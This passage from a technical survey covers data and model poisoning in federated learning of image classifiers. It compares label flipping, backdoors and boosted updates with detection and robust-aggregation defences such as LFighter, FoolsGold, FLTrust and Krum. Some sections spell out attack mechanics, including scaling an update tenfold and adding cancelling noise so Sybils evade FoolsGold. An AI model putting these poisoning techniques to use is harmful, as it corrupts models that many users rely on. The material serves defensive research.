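A backdoor attacker therefore usually has to act during training and again when someone uses the model, by placing the trigger on an input. Label flipping requires no action after training, but it is easier to detect because a test set of ordinary, correctly labelled images contains inputs that the model gets wrong. That test set reveals little about a backdoor if none of its images carries the trigger.

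Honest clients' updates also counteract a backdoor less, because these clients normally have no examples with the trigger, as in the sketch experiment by Perifanis and Pavlidis.

Some attacks fall between label flipping and backdoors. In an edge-case attack, the attacker relabels only rare examples, without adding a trigger. Xie and colleagues list this as a form of label flipping, while Sun and colleagues use the term "semantic backdoor" for flipping the labels of images that share a natural feature. According to Xie and colleagues, an edge-case attack works best when the attacker holds most of the rare examples, and honest updates erase its effect when honest clients hold more of them. The one-half model would predict this if $q$ counted only the rare examples instead of the whole class.

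### Boosting one client's update

A malicious client can also gain influence by multiplying its update. Bhagoji, Chakraborty and colleagues tested this in *Analyzing Federated Learning through an Adversarial Lens* (2018), using ten clients that trained in every round on IID data from Fashion-MNIST. The one malicious client tried to make the global model classify a single image of a sandal as a sneaker.

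The malicious client first trained on that image with the false label, which gave it an update $\Delta_m$. It then multiplied the update by a factor $\lambda$ before sending it. If client $k$ has weight $v_k$ in the average, the new global model is

$$w_{t+1} = w_t + \sum_{k \neq m} v_k \Delta_k + v_m \lambda \Delta_m .$$

With ten equal clients, the weight $v_m$ is one tenth. Setting $\lambda = 10$ cancels it, so the malicious update reaches the global model at full size. The model's confidence that the sandal was a sneaker was 0.63 in round 2, 0.93 in round 3 and 0.99 in round 4. When the attacker also used the previous round to estimate what the other clients would send, the model's confidence in those rounds was 0.82, 0.98 and 1.0. The model still performed well on the validation data.

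Bhagoji and colleagues then tried false labels alone, adding 1,000 copies of the sandal image, labelled "sneaker", to the malicious client's data without boosting its update. The global model's prediction for the image did not change. The other nine clients held about 5,400 correctly labelled sandals, and averaging reduced the malicious update to a tenth of its size. The experiment shows how much boosting adds, but it doesn't show that label flipping fails in general, because the attacker relabelled copies of one image rather than a whole class.

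Boosting is model poisoning because the client multiplies its update after training, which requires control of its software and not just its data. The attacker can choose any factor unless the server caps the length of updates. Oversampling is closer to label flipping because it shifts weight between a client's own examples without multiplying the finished update. An attacker can oversample by copying examples, which alters only the data, or by changing the example weights in the training code.

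The boosted update was easy to recognise in this experiment. In every round, the malicious client's own model was more than ten percentage points less accurate on validation data than the global model, and its parameter changes had a visibly different distribution from those of honest clients. When the malicious client trained on a mixture of true and false labels, boosting also harmed the global model's general performance, because it amplified the whole update, including the part learned from true labels.

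Some studies use the name "label flipping" for attacks that also scale up model updates. *Blockchain-based Federated Learning with SMPC Model Verification Against Poisoning Attack* (Kalapaaking, Khalil and Yi, 2023) describes a "label-flipping attack" on a network of hospitals in which malicious participants can also scale up their trained parameters. Results from such combined attacks can overstate the effect of false labels alone.

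Gupta and colleagues' sign-flipping and noise attacks are simple examples of disruption, the third attack that Liang and colleagues rate High. These attacks don't require false labels, but the attacker must control the update.

### The methods compared

| Method | What the attacker needs | What it changes | What remains visible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label flipping, one class | Control of labels on clients with source-class examples | Labels of one class | Low source recall |
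| Several classes to one target | Control of labels on clients with examples of those classes | Labels of several classes | Low recall in each source class and many false predictions of the target |
| Fixed offset | Control of labels | Every label | Low overall accuracy |
| Generated examples | The global model and the computing power to train a generator | Adds artificial images with false labels | Low source recall, if the effect carries over to real images |
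| Oversampling | Control of labels, plus copied examples or altered training code | The weight of relabelled examples | In an image generator, wrong images for the target label |
| Backdoor | Examples with a trigger or special property, and usually a way to place the trigger on later inputs | Inputs, labels or both; sometimes the update too | Little on ordinary test data; errors on inputs with the trigger |
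| Boosted update | Control of the client's software and an estimate of its weight | The size of the update | An inaccurate local model and unusual parameter changes, unless the attacker disguises them |
| Disruption by sign flipping or noise | Control of the client's software | The direction or values of the update | Low overall accuracy, or training that fails to converge |

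## Finding malicious clients from their updates

The server never receives a client's labels, so it has to detect label flipping from the updates or from something else that clients report. Some detection methods look at the gradients of particular output neurons or at how similar clients are to each other. Others rely on clean data, on rounds without an attacker, or on how well the global model fits each client's labels. All of them depend on assumptions about how honest clients behave, which honest clients with unusual data can violate.

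### The weights of one output neuron

Tolpegin and colleagues look for malicious clients in the weights of a single output neuron, the row of the output layer that belongs to one class. For a class that the server suspects of being the source class, the method works as follows:

1. For each client sampled in a round, the server subtracts the new global model from the client's trained model.
2. It keeps only the weights of the suspected class's output neuron and adds them to a list.
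3. After many rounds, it standardises the list so that every weight has a mean of zero and the same variance.
4. It uses principal component analysis to reduce each entry to two numbers, and plots the entries as points.

A server that doesn't suspect a particular source class repeats this for every class. It doesn't have to guess the target class, because flipping an example's label reverses the direction of its gradient at the source neuron whichever target the attacker chose.

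They tested the method on their 50-client systems for CIFAR-10 and Fashion-MNIST, with 2%, 4%, 10% and 20% of clients malicious. In all eight plots, the malicious updates formed a visibly separate cluster, even when just one client was malicious.

Combining updates from many rounds probably made malicious clients easier to find. With five clients per round over 190 rounds, each plot has about 950 points, and a lone malicious client among 50 contributes about 19 of them. In a single round, it contributes one point at most, which could be an outlier by chance. But an attacker who starts flipping labels shortly before training ends leaves few points to find, and the last rounds matter most for the finished model.

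The algorithm ends with a plot, so someone has to decide which cluster is malicious. Tolpegin and colleagues give no rule for deciding and don't count how many honest clients the server would exclude by mistake. They also tested only on IID data, but when clients hold different amounts of the source class, honest updates to that class's output neuron also differ from one another.

### Clustering two output neurons

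LFighter, by Jebreel and colleagues, automates the decision. It uses their finding that the gradients of the source and target neurons stay large during an attack while the others shrink. In each round, the server does the following:

1. It adds up the gradient sizes of each output neuron over all clients. The two neurons with the largest totals belong to the suspected source and target classes.
2. It takes each client's gradients for those two neurons and sorts the clients into two clusters with k-means, a standard clustering method.
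3. It gives each cluster a score and excludes the cluster with the lower one.
4. It applies FedAvg to the remaining updates.

The score combines the size of a cluster with how widely its gradients spread. If $m$ clients train in the round and $\theta_{ij}$ is the angle between the gradients of clients $i$ and $j$, the score of cluster $C$ is

$$\text{score}(C) = \frac{|C|}{m} \cdot \frac{1}{|C|} \sum_{i \in C} \max_{j \in C} \theta_{ij} .$$

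Malicious clients share an objective, so their gradients tend to be more alike than those of honest clients. Suppose six of 20 clients are malicious, and the widest angles between gradients average 40 degrees in the malicious cluster and 90 degrees in the honest one. Multiplying each average by the cluster's share of clients gives scores of 12 and 63, and the server excludes the malicious cluster because its score is lower. With ten malicious clients and the same angles, the scores are 20 and 45, so the method can work even when both clusters are the same size.

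It fails if the honest clients form the tighter group. With eight malicious clients at 80 degrees and twelve honest ones at 40, the scores are 32 and 24, and the server excludes the honest majority. An attacker could try to cause this by giving its clients more varied data.

LFighter also removes honest clients even when there is no attack, because k-means always produces two clusters and the server always excludes one. In Jebreel and colleagues' tests without malicious clients, this did little harm, probably because the remaining clients held similar data.

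The experiments varied the share of malicious clients from 0% to 50%. On MNIST with IID data, nearly all the methods coped with up to 40% malicious clients and even plain averaging did well, so the task was too easy to distinguish between them. CIFAR-10 was harder. The table shows how much source recall varied during training, as the standard deviation divided by the mean. This ratio is above zero even without an attack because recall starts low and rises.

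| Malicious clients | FedAvg, IID | LFighter, IID | FedAvg, non-IID | LFighter, non-IID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.13 | 0.13 | 0.14 | 0.14 |
| 10% | 0.16 | 0.14 | 0.19 | 0.14 |
| 20% | 0.19 | 0.13 | 0.21 | 0.14 |
| 30% | 0.23 | 0.14 | 0.23 | 0.15 |
| 40% | 0.26 | 0.14 | 0.28 | 0.15 |
| 50% | 0.36 | 0.24 | 0.38 | 0.17 |

When up to 40% of clients were malicious, LFighter kept source recall almost as steady as in an unattacked system. Jebreel and colleagues write that on IID data it excluded every malicious client even at 50%. The jump to 0.24 suggests that it missed some in earlier rounds, since their other results cover only the last ten rounds.

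When each client holds a single class, LFighter uses a different procedure. It chooses the number of clusters from the data, looks for two clusters whose gradients are largest for the same neuron, and excludes the smaller one. If some clients relabel 7s as 1s, these two clusters are the malicious clients and the honest clients that hold 1s. The method therefore requires fewer malicious clients than honest clients with the target class. The MNIST test had four malicious clients and ten honest clients with the target class.

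The server also excludes any client that belongs to no cluster. This removes a lone attacker, but also any honest client that is the only one with data from its class. In the system that Fung and colleagues attacked, each of the ten honest clients held a different digit, so this rule could have excluded all of them.

To choose between the two procedures, the server has to know roughly how the data are distributed. Jebreel and colleagues suggest looking at the shape of the clusters, inferring from the updates which classes clients hold, or asking the clients directly, though a malicious client could lie.

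### Penalising updates that are too alike

Fung and colleagues designed FoolsGold against Sybils. Sybils that all relabel 1s as 7s push the model in the same direction round after round, while honest clients with different data push it in different directions. FoolsGold lowers the weight of clients whose updates are too similar:

1. The server adds up each client's updates over all rounds so far, which gives a vector $H_i$. Single updates are noisy, so the sum shows a client's direction more clearly.
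2. For each pair of clients, it computes the cosine similarity of these vectors, using mainly the output-layer weights that matter most for predictions:

$$s_{ij} = \frac{H_i \cdot H_j}{\lVert H_i \rVert\, \lVert H_j \rVert}$$

3. It finds each client's highest similarity to any other client, $v_i = \max_j s_{ij}$. If client $j$ has a higher maximum than client $i$, it multiplies $s_{ij}$ by $v_i/v_j$. This protects an honest client that happens to resemble a Sybil.
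4. It gives each client the weight $\alpha_i = 1 - \max_j s_{ij}$ and divides all the weights by the largest one.
5. It replaces each weight with $\kappa\left(\ln\frac{\alpha_i}{1-\alpha_i} + 0.5\right)$, limited to the range from 0 to 1, where $\kappa$ is a setting.
6. It multiplies each client's update by its weight and adds the results to the global model.

Cosine similarity doesn't depend on the length of an update, so Sybils can't hide by scaling their updates. With $\kappa = 1$, the value used in the experiments, step 5 sets weights below about 0.38 to zero and weights above about 0.62 to one.

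Suppose two Sybils have a similarity of 0.95 to each other and 0.30 to an honest client. Step 3 reduces the honest client's similarity to $0.30 \times 0.30/0.95 \approx 0.095$. Its weight is then 0.905, and each Sybil's is 0.05. Dividing by the largest weight changes these to 1 and 0.055. Step 5 leaves the honest client's weight at 1 and sets both Sybils' weights to zero.

More Sybils don't help the attacker, because only the highest similarity counts. On MNIST, FoolsGold stopped 990 Sybils that tried to overpower ten honest clients. Fung and colleagues also tested five Sybils against ten honest clients on MNIST and on VGGFace2, a set of face photographs. They varied the data from one class per client to fully IID, and the attack success rate stayed below 1% for every mixture. These experiments used only the current round's updates. A separate test with very small training batches showed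 that the accumulated history helps when updates are noisy.

A lone attacker usually goes undetected because no other client sends closely similar updates, so FoolsGold penalises it no more than the honest clients. When Fung and colleagues tested different numbers of Sybils, FoolsGold did worst against a single malicious client. On the network-traffic data, it also penalised an honest client for resembling the lone attacker.

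They therefore suggest combining FoolsGold with Multi-Krum, a robust aggregation rule, set to remove one client per round. The combination stopped a lone attacker and five Sybils at the same time, which neither method did alone.

FoolsGold also fails when honest clients resemble each other more than malicious clients do. Suppose each honest client's highest similarity to another client is 0.97, and each malicious client's is 0.90. Their weights start at 0.03 and 0.10, and dividing both by the larger weight gives 0.3 and 1. Step 5 then excludes the honest clients and leaves the malicious ones at full weight.

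Jebreel and colleagues saw such a reversal on MNIST with IID data. When malicious clients were present, source recall fell sharply and the attack success rate rose to nearly 100%. Both results were far worse than under plain averaging. They attribute this to the similarity of the honest clients' gradients.

The length of local training may explain why Fung and colleagues had better results with IID digits. Their MNIST clients took one step on 50 images, so honest updates differed by chance. In Jebreel and colleagues' experiment, clients trained for three passes over about 600 images, which averages out much of that noise.

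An attacker who knows about FoolsGold can also make its Sybils look different from each other. Two Sybils with malicious updates $a_1$ and $a_2$ can send $a_1 + \zeta$ and $a_2 - \zeta$, where $\zeta$ is random noise. The noise makes the updates less similar but cancels when the server adds them. On MNIST, this attack succeeded when the server compared all the weights but failed when it compared only the most influential 10% of weights or fewer.

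In a stronger version of the attack, the Sybils measure how similar their updates are to one another and send poisoned updates only while that similarity is below a threshold. This can work, but with a threshold of 0.01, the attacker needs at least ten Sybils for each honest client that holds the source class. Under plain averaging, the Sybils only need to outnumber those clients.

### Comparing updates with a clean reference

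FLTrust, which Cao and colleagues published in 2021, requires a small set of correctly labelled examples on the server, the root set. In each round, the server trains the current model on the root set, which gives a reference update $\Delta_0$. It scores each client's update by its cosine similarity to the reference and sets negative scores to zero:

$$s_k = \max\left(0,\ \frac{\Delta_k \cdot \Delta_0}{\lVert \Delta_k \rVert\, \lVert \Delta_0 \rVert}\right)$$

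The server then scales every update to the length of the reference and averages them with the scores as weights:

$$w_{t+1} = w_t + \frac{1}{\sum_k s_k} \sum_k s_k \frac{\lVert \Delta_0 \rVert}{\lVert \Delta_k \rVert}\, \Delta_k$$

A client gains nothing by boosting its update or inflating its number of examples, because the formula uses neither the update's size nor the number of examples. If every score is zero, the server uses only the reference update.

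Perifanis and Pavlidis tested FLTrust against their circle-to-donut attack, using the same ten clients as in their FedAvg test and a root set of 100 sketches per class.

| Malicious clients | Success, FedAvg | Success, FLTrust | Malicious weight, FedAvg | Malicious weight, FLTrust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 of 10 | 0.6% | 0.6% | 0% | 0% |
| 1 of 10 | 0.6% | 0.6% | 9.8% | 6.3% |
| 3 of 10 | 12.6% | 0.8% | 34.3% | 19.0% |
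| 5 of 10 | 0.6% | 0.6% | 50.1% | 39.8% |
| 10 of 10 | 97.8% | 97.8% | 100% | 100% |

With three malicious clients, the defense reduced the number of test circles misclassified as donuts from 63 to four, compared with three when there was no attack. Overall accuracy was 97.64%, compared with 96.48% under FedAvg. Without an attack, the two methods' accuracy differed by only 0.04 percentage points.

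FLTrust achieved this without excluding any clients, since even the malicious ones had positive scores. Giving all ten clients equal weight would alone have reduced the malicious share from 34.3% to 30%, and the scores reduced it further to 19%.

The one-half model helps explain why a partial reduction was enough. The three malicious clients held 64% of all circles, and circles made up about 21% of their data but only 6% of the honest clients' data. Weighting the two groups at 19% and 81% gives

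$$q \approx \frac{0.19 \times 0.21}{0.19 \times 0.21 + 0.81 \times 0.06} \approx 0.45 ,$$

which is below one half. This is a rough estimate, because it treats each group as uniform and ignores the rescaling of updates.

When all ten clients were malicious, FLTrust only delayed the attack. The success rate passed 80% in round 9 instead of round 7. The malicious updates still partly matched the reference update, and the reference update isn't part of the average, so the scores could only shift weight from one malicious client to another.

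The evidence that FLTrust stops label flipping is weaker than five rows of results suggest. Only the run with three malicious clients tests the defence, because with one or five the attack had no effect even under FedAvg. Perifanis and Pavlidis ran it once. They also point out that the root set came from the same distribution as the test images, which favours FLTrust, and that their attackers did not adapt their attack to FLTrust.

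The main practical requirement is the root set. Jebreel and colleagues object that a server that isn't supposed to see client data often can't realistically obtain clean data representative of all clients. The requirement was easy to meet in the sketch experiment because the operator had trained the model centrally before the clients refined it, and could keep some of that training data.

### Checking how well the model fits each client's labels

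*AntiFLipper* (Rahman, Hasan and colleagues, 2025) moves the check to the clients. Before local training, each client measures the global model's accuracy on its own labelled data and reports the result. If honest clients have shaped most of the model, it should be less accurate on flipped labels than on true ones.

The server keeps a trust score $\tau_j$ for each client, which starts at $1/N$ for $N$ clients. It compares each reported accuracy $a_j$ with the mean $\bar a$ and changes the trust score by the squared difference:

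$$\tau_j \leftarrow \tau_j \pm \eta\,(a_j - \bar a)^2$$

The sign is negative for clients below the mean. The rate $\eta$ was 0.1 in the experiments. The server sets negative scores to zero, rescales all scores to add up to one, and uses them as weights in the average. From the third round on, it counts the rounds in which a client's trust is below 0.0005, and permanently excludes the client after six.

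The tests used 100 clients for MNIST and 20 for CIFAR-10, with 40% of them malicious.

| Data | Malicious clients excluded | Honest clients excluded | Last exclusion by round | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, IID | 40 of 40 | 0 of 60 | 9 | 97.06% |
| MNIST, non-IID | 40 of 40 | 0 of 60 | 11 | 96.77% |
| CIFAR-10, IID | 8 of 8 | 0 of 12 | 15 | 70.09% |
| CIFAR-10, non-IID | 8 of 8 | 0 of 12 | 18 | 68.23% |

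The accuracy figures are averages over all training rounds, so they are lower than a finished model's would be. Rahman and colleagues report no runs without an attack, so they don't show how much the defence lowers accuracy when every client is honest.

The attack in these tests was also much easier to detect than flipping one class. The malicious clients swapped the labels in five pairs (0 with 1, 2 with 3, and so on), so all their labels were wrong. A model that classifies 97% of digits correctly would score close to zero on such data. With 40 of 100 clients malicious, the penalty in one round is about 0.033, more than three times the starting trust of 0.01.

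If the same clients relabelled only 1s as 7s, the model's predictions would still match about 87% of their labels. The gap would be about a tenth as large and the squared penalty about a hundredth as large, or 0.0003 per round. By the same formula, trust would take about 30 rounds to fall below the threshold, and exclusion would take several more. This assumes that the model is 97% accurate from the start and that honest clients don't differ from one another. If they do, the smaller gap could be hard to distinguish from those differences.

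AntiFLipper also depends on clients reporting their accuracy truthfully, because a malicious client could keep its trust by reporting a false value near the mean. Rahman and colleagues therefore assume that clients train and evaluate in a protected environment, where an attacker can change the labels but not the code. This assumption fits an attacker who can only influence what a device records, but it excludes the stronger attackers that most defences consider.

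The method takes about 3 milliseconds per round on the server for MNIST, compared with about 120 for LFighter. This excludes the extra work on the clients, which Rahman and colleagues estimate at 11% of training time if each client checks all its data.

A client must participate in at least six rounds before it can be excluded. In the phone systems that Avent and colleagues describe, a device may take part only once, so a malicious phone would be gone before it could be excluded. FoolsGold's use of accumulated history has the same limitation.

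### Learning what honest updates look like

*GShield* (Sameera, Nicolazzo and colleagues, 2025) assumes that the first rounds, which it calls safe rounds, contain no malicious clients. It uses these rounds instead of clean data to establish what normal updates look like. The server clusters the updates from these rounds by cosine similarity and treats the largest dense cluster as normal. It records the mean and variance of the similarity scores in that cluster and fits a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution to them. In later rounds, it averages only the updates whose scores fit this distribution.

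The method needs no root set and no estimate of how many clients are malicious. It learns what a normal update looks like instead of tracking each client's history, so it may also suit systems where different devices train in each round.

Requiring safe early rounds is a strong condition, however, because a server that could verify that no early participant was malicious would already have part of what a defence is meant to provide. If malicious clients take part from the start, choosing a dense cluster could favour them, since Jebreel and colleagues found that malicious updates often form the denser group.

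Gradients change as the model's predictions become more confident, so a distribution fitted to updates from the first few rounds may not describe honest clients' updates a hundred rounds later.

Sameera and colleagues tested GShield on tabular and image data against four other defences: FLAME, Krum, the median and the trimmed mean. They report that it improved accuracy on the attacked class by 43% to 65% after it removed malicious and low-quality clients. The size of the improvement depends on whether these figures are percentage points or relative gains. If accuracy on that class was 40%, a relative gain of 43% would raise it to 57%, but a gain of 43 percentage points would raise it to 83%.

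GShield also excludes low-quality updates by design, so it can exclude an honest client whose data is noisy or poor. Counting only malicious clients would not show these exclusions.

### Results that other researchers have checked

Most of these results come from the people who designed the methods. In the main independent comparison, Rahman and colleagues tested three of the older methods against their own attack, again with 40% of clients malicious. The figures are average accuracy over all rounds.

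| Method | MNIST, IID | MNIST, non-IID | CIFAR-10, IID | CIFAR-10, non-IID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FedAvg, no defence | 51.85% | 53.99% | 47.21% | 50.95% |
| Tolpegin and colleagues' method | 97.45% | 96.80% | 70.28% | 53.58% |
| LFighter | 97.45% | 96.76% | 69.96% | 64.58% |
| FoolsGold | 0.36% | 3.58% | 70.13% | 56.01% |
| AntiFLipper | 97.06% | 96.77% | 70.09% | 68.23% |

With FoolsGold, accuracy on MNIST was 0.36%, far below the 10% expected from random guessing. Because the attack swaps pairs of digits, a model that learns the false labels perfectly gets almost every digit wrong. FoolsGold must therefore have kept the malicious clients and suppressed the honest ones, the same reversal that Jebreel and colleagues saw. Rahman and colleagues attribute the failure to differences between honest clients in the non-IID test, but accuracy was even lower with IID data, which fits the explanation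 that honest clients were too similar.

The two groups also agree that FoolsGold works well on CIFAR-10 with IID data and much less well with non-IID data. For non-IID MNIST, Jebreel and colleagues reported better results than Rahman and colleagues. But even in Jebreel and colleagues' runs, the variation in source recall rose from 0.19 with 30% malicious clients to 1.35 with 40%, the share used in the later test.

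In Rahman and colleagues' comparison, LFighter was the best of the older methods on non-IID CIFAR-10, but it was still 3.65 points behind AntiFLipper, so it did not fully protect the model. Tolpegin and colleagues' method did as well as any on IID data but beat plain averaging by only 2.6 points on non-IID CIFAR-10. Their method produces a plot, and Rahman and colleagues don't explain how they turned it into an automatic decision, which could have affected the result.

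None of this is an exact replication, because the attack relabelled all ten classes and so affects every output neuron, while LFighter examines only two. Rahman and colleagues used nearly the same clients, data splits and training settings as Jebreel and colleagues. If they also reused the code, the agreement between the two groups is weaker evidence than it appears.

Perifanis and Pavlidis tested FLTrust independently of its inventors, but their test covers only one model and one effective attack. The results for AntiFLipper and GShield come from their developers.

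### Honest clients with unusual data

A client that holds rare classes, is in a different region or has a poor camera sends unusual updates for innocent reasons. Detection methods measure how unusual a client is but cannot measure intent. Rahman and colleagues acknowledge that their method may be unable to distinguish an honest client with very uneven classes or noisy labels from a label flipper.

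Difficult data and flipped labels can lower a client's reported accuracy by similar amounts. In the experiment by Perifanis and Pavlidis, the starting model was about seven points less accurate on the clients' difficult sketches than on the test images. If one honest client held such sketches and the others held ordinary ones, its reported accuracy would be about seven points below theirs. Relabelling one of ten equally common classes lowers a client's reported accuracy by about ten points.

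The non-IID tests of these methods were fairly mild. Rahman and colleagues drew each client's class proportions from a Dirichlet distribution with parameter 1, as did Jebreel and colleagues in their main non-IID tests. Smaller values make clients differ more, and Rahman and colleagues state that their results don't cover a value such as 0.1.

When each client held only one digit, FoolsGold suppressed honest clients because those with the same digit sent similar updates. In some of these runs, Jebreel and colleagues found good source recall and a low attack success rate but poor overall accuracy. A defence can therefore appear to stop the attack while damaging the model in other ways.

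Excluding honest clients by mistake can also help the attacker directly. Suppose ten honest clients each hold the same number of source-class examples, and four malicious clients each relabel that many. The attacker then controls a share $q = 4/14$, or 29%, of the source-class labels. If the server excludes seven of the honest clients and misses the malicious ones, $q$ rises to $4/7$, or 57%, which gives the attacker a majority with no additional clients.

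When malicious clients are rare, even a low error rate can make the server exclude more honest clients than malicious ones. If one client in 1,000 is malicious and the server wrongly excludes 1% of honest clients, it removes about ten honest clients for every malicious one it catches.

### When the server sees only a sum

Secure aggregation is a cryptographic method that lets the server learn the sum of the clients' updates without seeing any individual update. In the protocol that Bonawitz and colleagues published in 2017, each pair of clients agrees on a random number, which one client adds to its update and the other subtracts. Suppose client A wants to change a parameter by 0.3 and client B by −0.1, and they agree on the number 5.2. A sends 5.5 and B sends −5.3. The server can't work out either client's change from its figure alone, but the two figures add up to 0.2, the correct total.

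Most detection methods need individual updates, which secure aggregation hides from the server. Without them, the server can't plot or cluster updates, compare clients, or measure each update against a reference. Fung and colleagues state that FoolsGold assumes the server does not use secure aggregation.

Operators have good reason to use it, because updates reveal information about private data. Perifanis and Pavlidis recovered the complete set of labels from the update alone of a client that took one training step on five sketches. From the combined update of five or ten clients, they got only 75% of the label counts right, worse than the 80% they would have got by assuming that all classes were equally common.

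The defences use the same part of the update that leaks clients' private labels. The gradient of an output neuron's bias can be negative only if the client has examples of that neuron's class. Perifanis and Pavlidis used this fact to infer private labels, and Jebreel and colleagues suggest using it to identify which classes each client holds. A server that can look for label flipping in this way can also learn something about every honest client's labels.

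Rahman and colleagues describe a defence by Shen and colleagues that aims to detect malicious clients while keeping their updates private. It combines secure aggregation with homomorphic encryption, which allows calculations on encrypted data. This requires more computation.

AntiFLipper could also be easier to adapt than the other methods, because the server needs only a weighted sum of the updates and one accuracy figure from each client. Each client could multiply its update by the weight the server assigns, then mask the result. A malicious client could cheat by using a larger weight, so this would again require protected software on every device. The accuracy figures would still reveal how well the model fits each client's data.

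## Robust aggregation, and when plain averaging does better

Robust aggregation changes the formula that combines clients' updates so that an unusual update has little effect, whoever sent it. Unlike detection, it doesn't try to identify malicious clients. Most robust rules come from research on attackers who can send any update. Label flippers can't do that, and when honest clients' data differ enough, plain averaging can withstand them better than the robust rules do.

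### Four rules and one example

Four rules appear in most comparisons:

- With the coordinate-wise median, the server takes each parameter separately, sorts the clients' values and keeps the middle one.
- With the trimmed mean, the server also sorts the values of each parameter, but it discards a fixed share of the largest and smallest and averages the rest.
- With Krum, the server keeps one client's whole update and discards all the others. If there are $n$ clients and at most $f$ are malicious, it adds up the squared distances from each update to its $n-f-2$ nearest neighbours and keeps the update with the lowest total. (Multi-Krum averages several updates with low totals.)
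- With norm bounding, also called norm clipping, the server shortens any update longer than a limit $M$ without changing its direction, and then averages:

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{k} \frac{\Delta_k}{\max\left(1,\ \lVert\Delta_k\rVert/M\right)}$$

The table applies these rules to a single parameter with four honest clients and one malicious client. The trimmed mean discards the highest and lowest values, Krum assumes one malicious client, and norm bounding uses a limit of 1.5.

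| | Extreme attack | Mild attack | Mild attack, uneven data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest clients send | 0.8, 1.0, 1.1, 1.2 | 0.8, 1.0, 1.1, 1.2 | 4, 0, 0, 0 |
| Malicious client sends | −10 | −0.5 | −1 |
| Average of honest clients | 1.03 | 1.03 | 1.00 |
| Plain mean | −1.18 | 0.72 | 0.60 |
| Median | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 |
| Trimmed mean | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0 |
| Krum | 1.10 | 1.10 | 0 |
| Norm bounding | 0.52 | 0.72 | 0.10 |

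Here, Krum scores each value by summing the squared distances to its two nearest neighbours. The score for 1.1 is $0.1^2 + 0.1^2 = 0.02$, the lowest of the five, while the score for −10 is about 238.

In the first column, one client reverses the sign of the plain mean, while every other rule gives the right sign. In the second, the plain mean shrinks by about a third but keeps the right sign. The last column could describe a parameter that matters for a class that only one honest client has examples of. That client's update is the most unusual of the five, so the median, the trimmed mean and Krum exclude it, and the plain mean is the closest to the honest average.

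### What the rules assume

A middle value is a good substitute for the honest average only if honest updates lie close together. *SoK* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of poisoning attacks and defences, accordingly lists the median, the trimmed mean and Krum as rules for balanced IID data, where clients hold equal amounts of similar data. It lists norm bounding as suitable for non-IID data too.

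All four rules also assume an honest majority. Krum requires $2f+2 < n$, where $f$ is the number of malicious clients and $n$ is the total, so it can handle at most three malicious clients among ten. The server has to supply a guess for $f$. A server using the trimmed mean has to guess how many values to trim, and malicious values can survive if it trims too few.

These rules protect against Byzantine attackers, named after a 1982 paper by Lamport, Shostak and Pease in which faulty participants can send any message. This worst-case assumption covers broken hardware as well as attackers who control a client's software. Malicious updates may not be small, so the server has to limit or ignore whatever looks extreme. Blanchard and colleagues published Krum in 2017 as the first rule for distributed gradient descent with a proof of resistance to Byzantine attackers. Norm bounding came instead from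 a 2019 study of backdoors.

Such a proof doesn't make a rule safe against every attack. In the "A Little is Enough" attack, malicious clients shift each parameter by an amount within the normal spread of honest updates. Zhang and colleagues say it can get past both Krum and the trimmed mean.

### The rules in one benchmark

Zhang and colleagues tested 17 defences against 15 attacks, on MNIST and CIFAR-10, with IID data and with class proportions drawn from a Dirichlet distribution with parameter 0.5. They didn't publish each rule's results against label flipping alone. They did publish the average success of label flipping over all the defences:

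| | MNIST, IID | MNIST, non-IID | CIFAR-10, IID | CIFAR-10, non-IID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One local step per round | 21.1% | 39.2% | 12.2% | 7.4% |
| Several local epochs per round | 25.5% | 20.6% | 12.0% | 4.7% |

On MNIST, label flipping had the lowest average success of the seven data-poisoning attacks. The standard backdoor attack, BadNets, averaged more than 70% on both datasets. Part of the difference may come from the settings, because by default a malicious client poisoned only 20 of the 64 images in a batch. Uneven data helped label flipping in only one of the four comparisons.

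Results for individual aggregation rules are available only as averages over all seven data-poisoning attacks, which are label flipping and six backdoors. The next table gives these averages for clients that train for several epochs per round, as in FedAvg.

| Rule | Success, MNIST IID | Success, MNIST non-IID | Success, CIFAR-10 IID | Success, CIFAR-10 non-IID | Accuracy, CIFAR-10 non-IID |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
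| Plain mean | 90.9% | 75.7% | 41.6% | 55.8% | 69.5% |
| Median | 59.4% | 49.7% | 51.6% | 59.2% | 74.3% |
| Trimmed mean | 82.7% | 60.7% | 54.0% | 61.7% | 75.9% |
| Krum | 20.0% | 45.8% | 7.9% | 10.5% | 55.2% |
| Multi-Krum | 19.0% | 54.6% | 8.3% | 8.2% | 71.9% |
| Norm bounding | 91.0% | 68.3% | 53.2% | 58.3% | 70.1% |

Krum and Multi-Krum gave the best protection of these rules in most columns. However, Krum's accuracy on uneven CIFAR-10 data was 14 points lower than the plain mean's, probably because Krum used only one client's update each round. On CIFAR-10, the attacks succeeded more often against the median, the trimmed mean and norm bounding than against the plain mean.

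These averages are weak evidence about label flipping because they mainly describe backdoors, which honest labels don't directly contradict. But they show that a rule designed for Byzantine attackers can do worse than no defence.

### The theorems on plain averaging

Peng and colleagues studied what happens when attackers can change only labels. Their theorems cover a simple form of training with $N$ clients, $R$ of them honest, who all hold the same number of examples. In each round, every client computes the gradient for one random example at the current global model, blends it into a running average of its earlier gradients, and sends the result to the server. The server combines these vectors and moves the model one step.

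The aim is to minimise $f(w) = \frac{1}{R}\sum_{k \in H} f_k(w)$, where $H$ is the set of honest clients and $f_k$ is the average loss on client $k$'s data. The results depend on these quantities:

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| $\delta$ | Share of clients that are malicious, $1 - R/N$ |
| $\xi$ | Heterogeneity: the greatest distance, for any model, between one honest client's gradient $\nabla f_k$ and the honest average $\nabla f$ |
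| $A$ | The greatest distance, for any model, between a malicious client's gradient and $\nabla f$ |
| $\sigma^2$ | Upper limit on the variance of the gradient from one random example around the client's own average gradient |
| $L$ | Limit on how fast the gradient changes: $\lVert\nabla f(u) - \nabla f(v)\rVert \le L\lVert u - v\rVert$ |
| $F_0$ | Starting loss minus a lower limit on the loss, $f(w_0) - f^*$ |
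| $T$ | Number of rounds |

One more number, $\rho$, describes the aggregation rule. Given any vectors $y_1, \dots, y_N$, of which those from honest clients average $\bar y$, a rule is $\rho$-robust if its output $y^*$ always satisfies

$$\lVert y^* - \bar y\rVert \le \rho\, \max_{k \in H} \lVert y_k - \bar y\rVert .$$

The malicious vectors don't appear on the right-hand side, so the guarantee holds whatever they contain.

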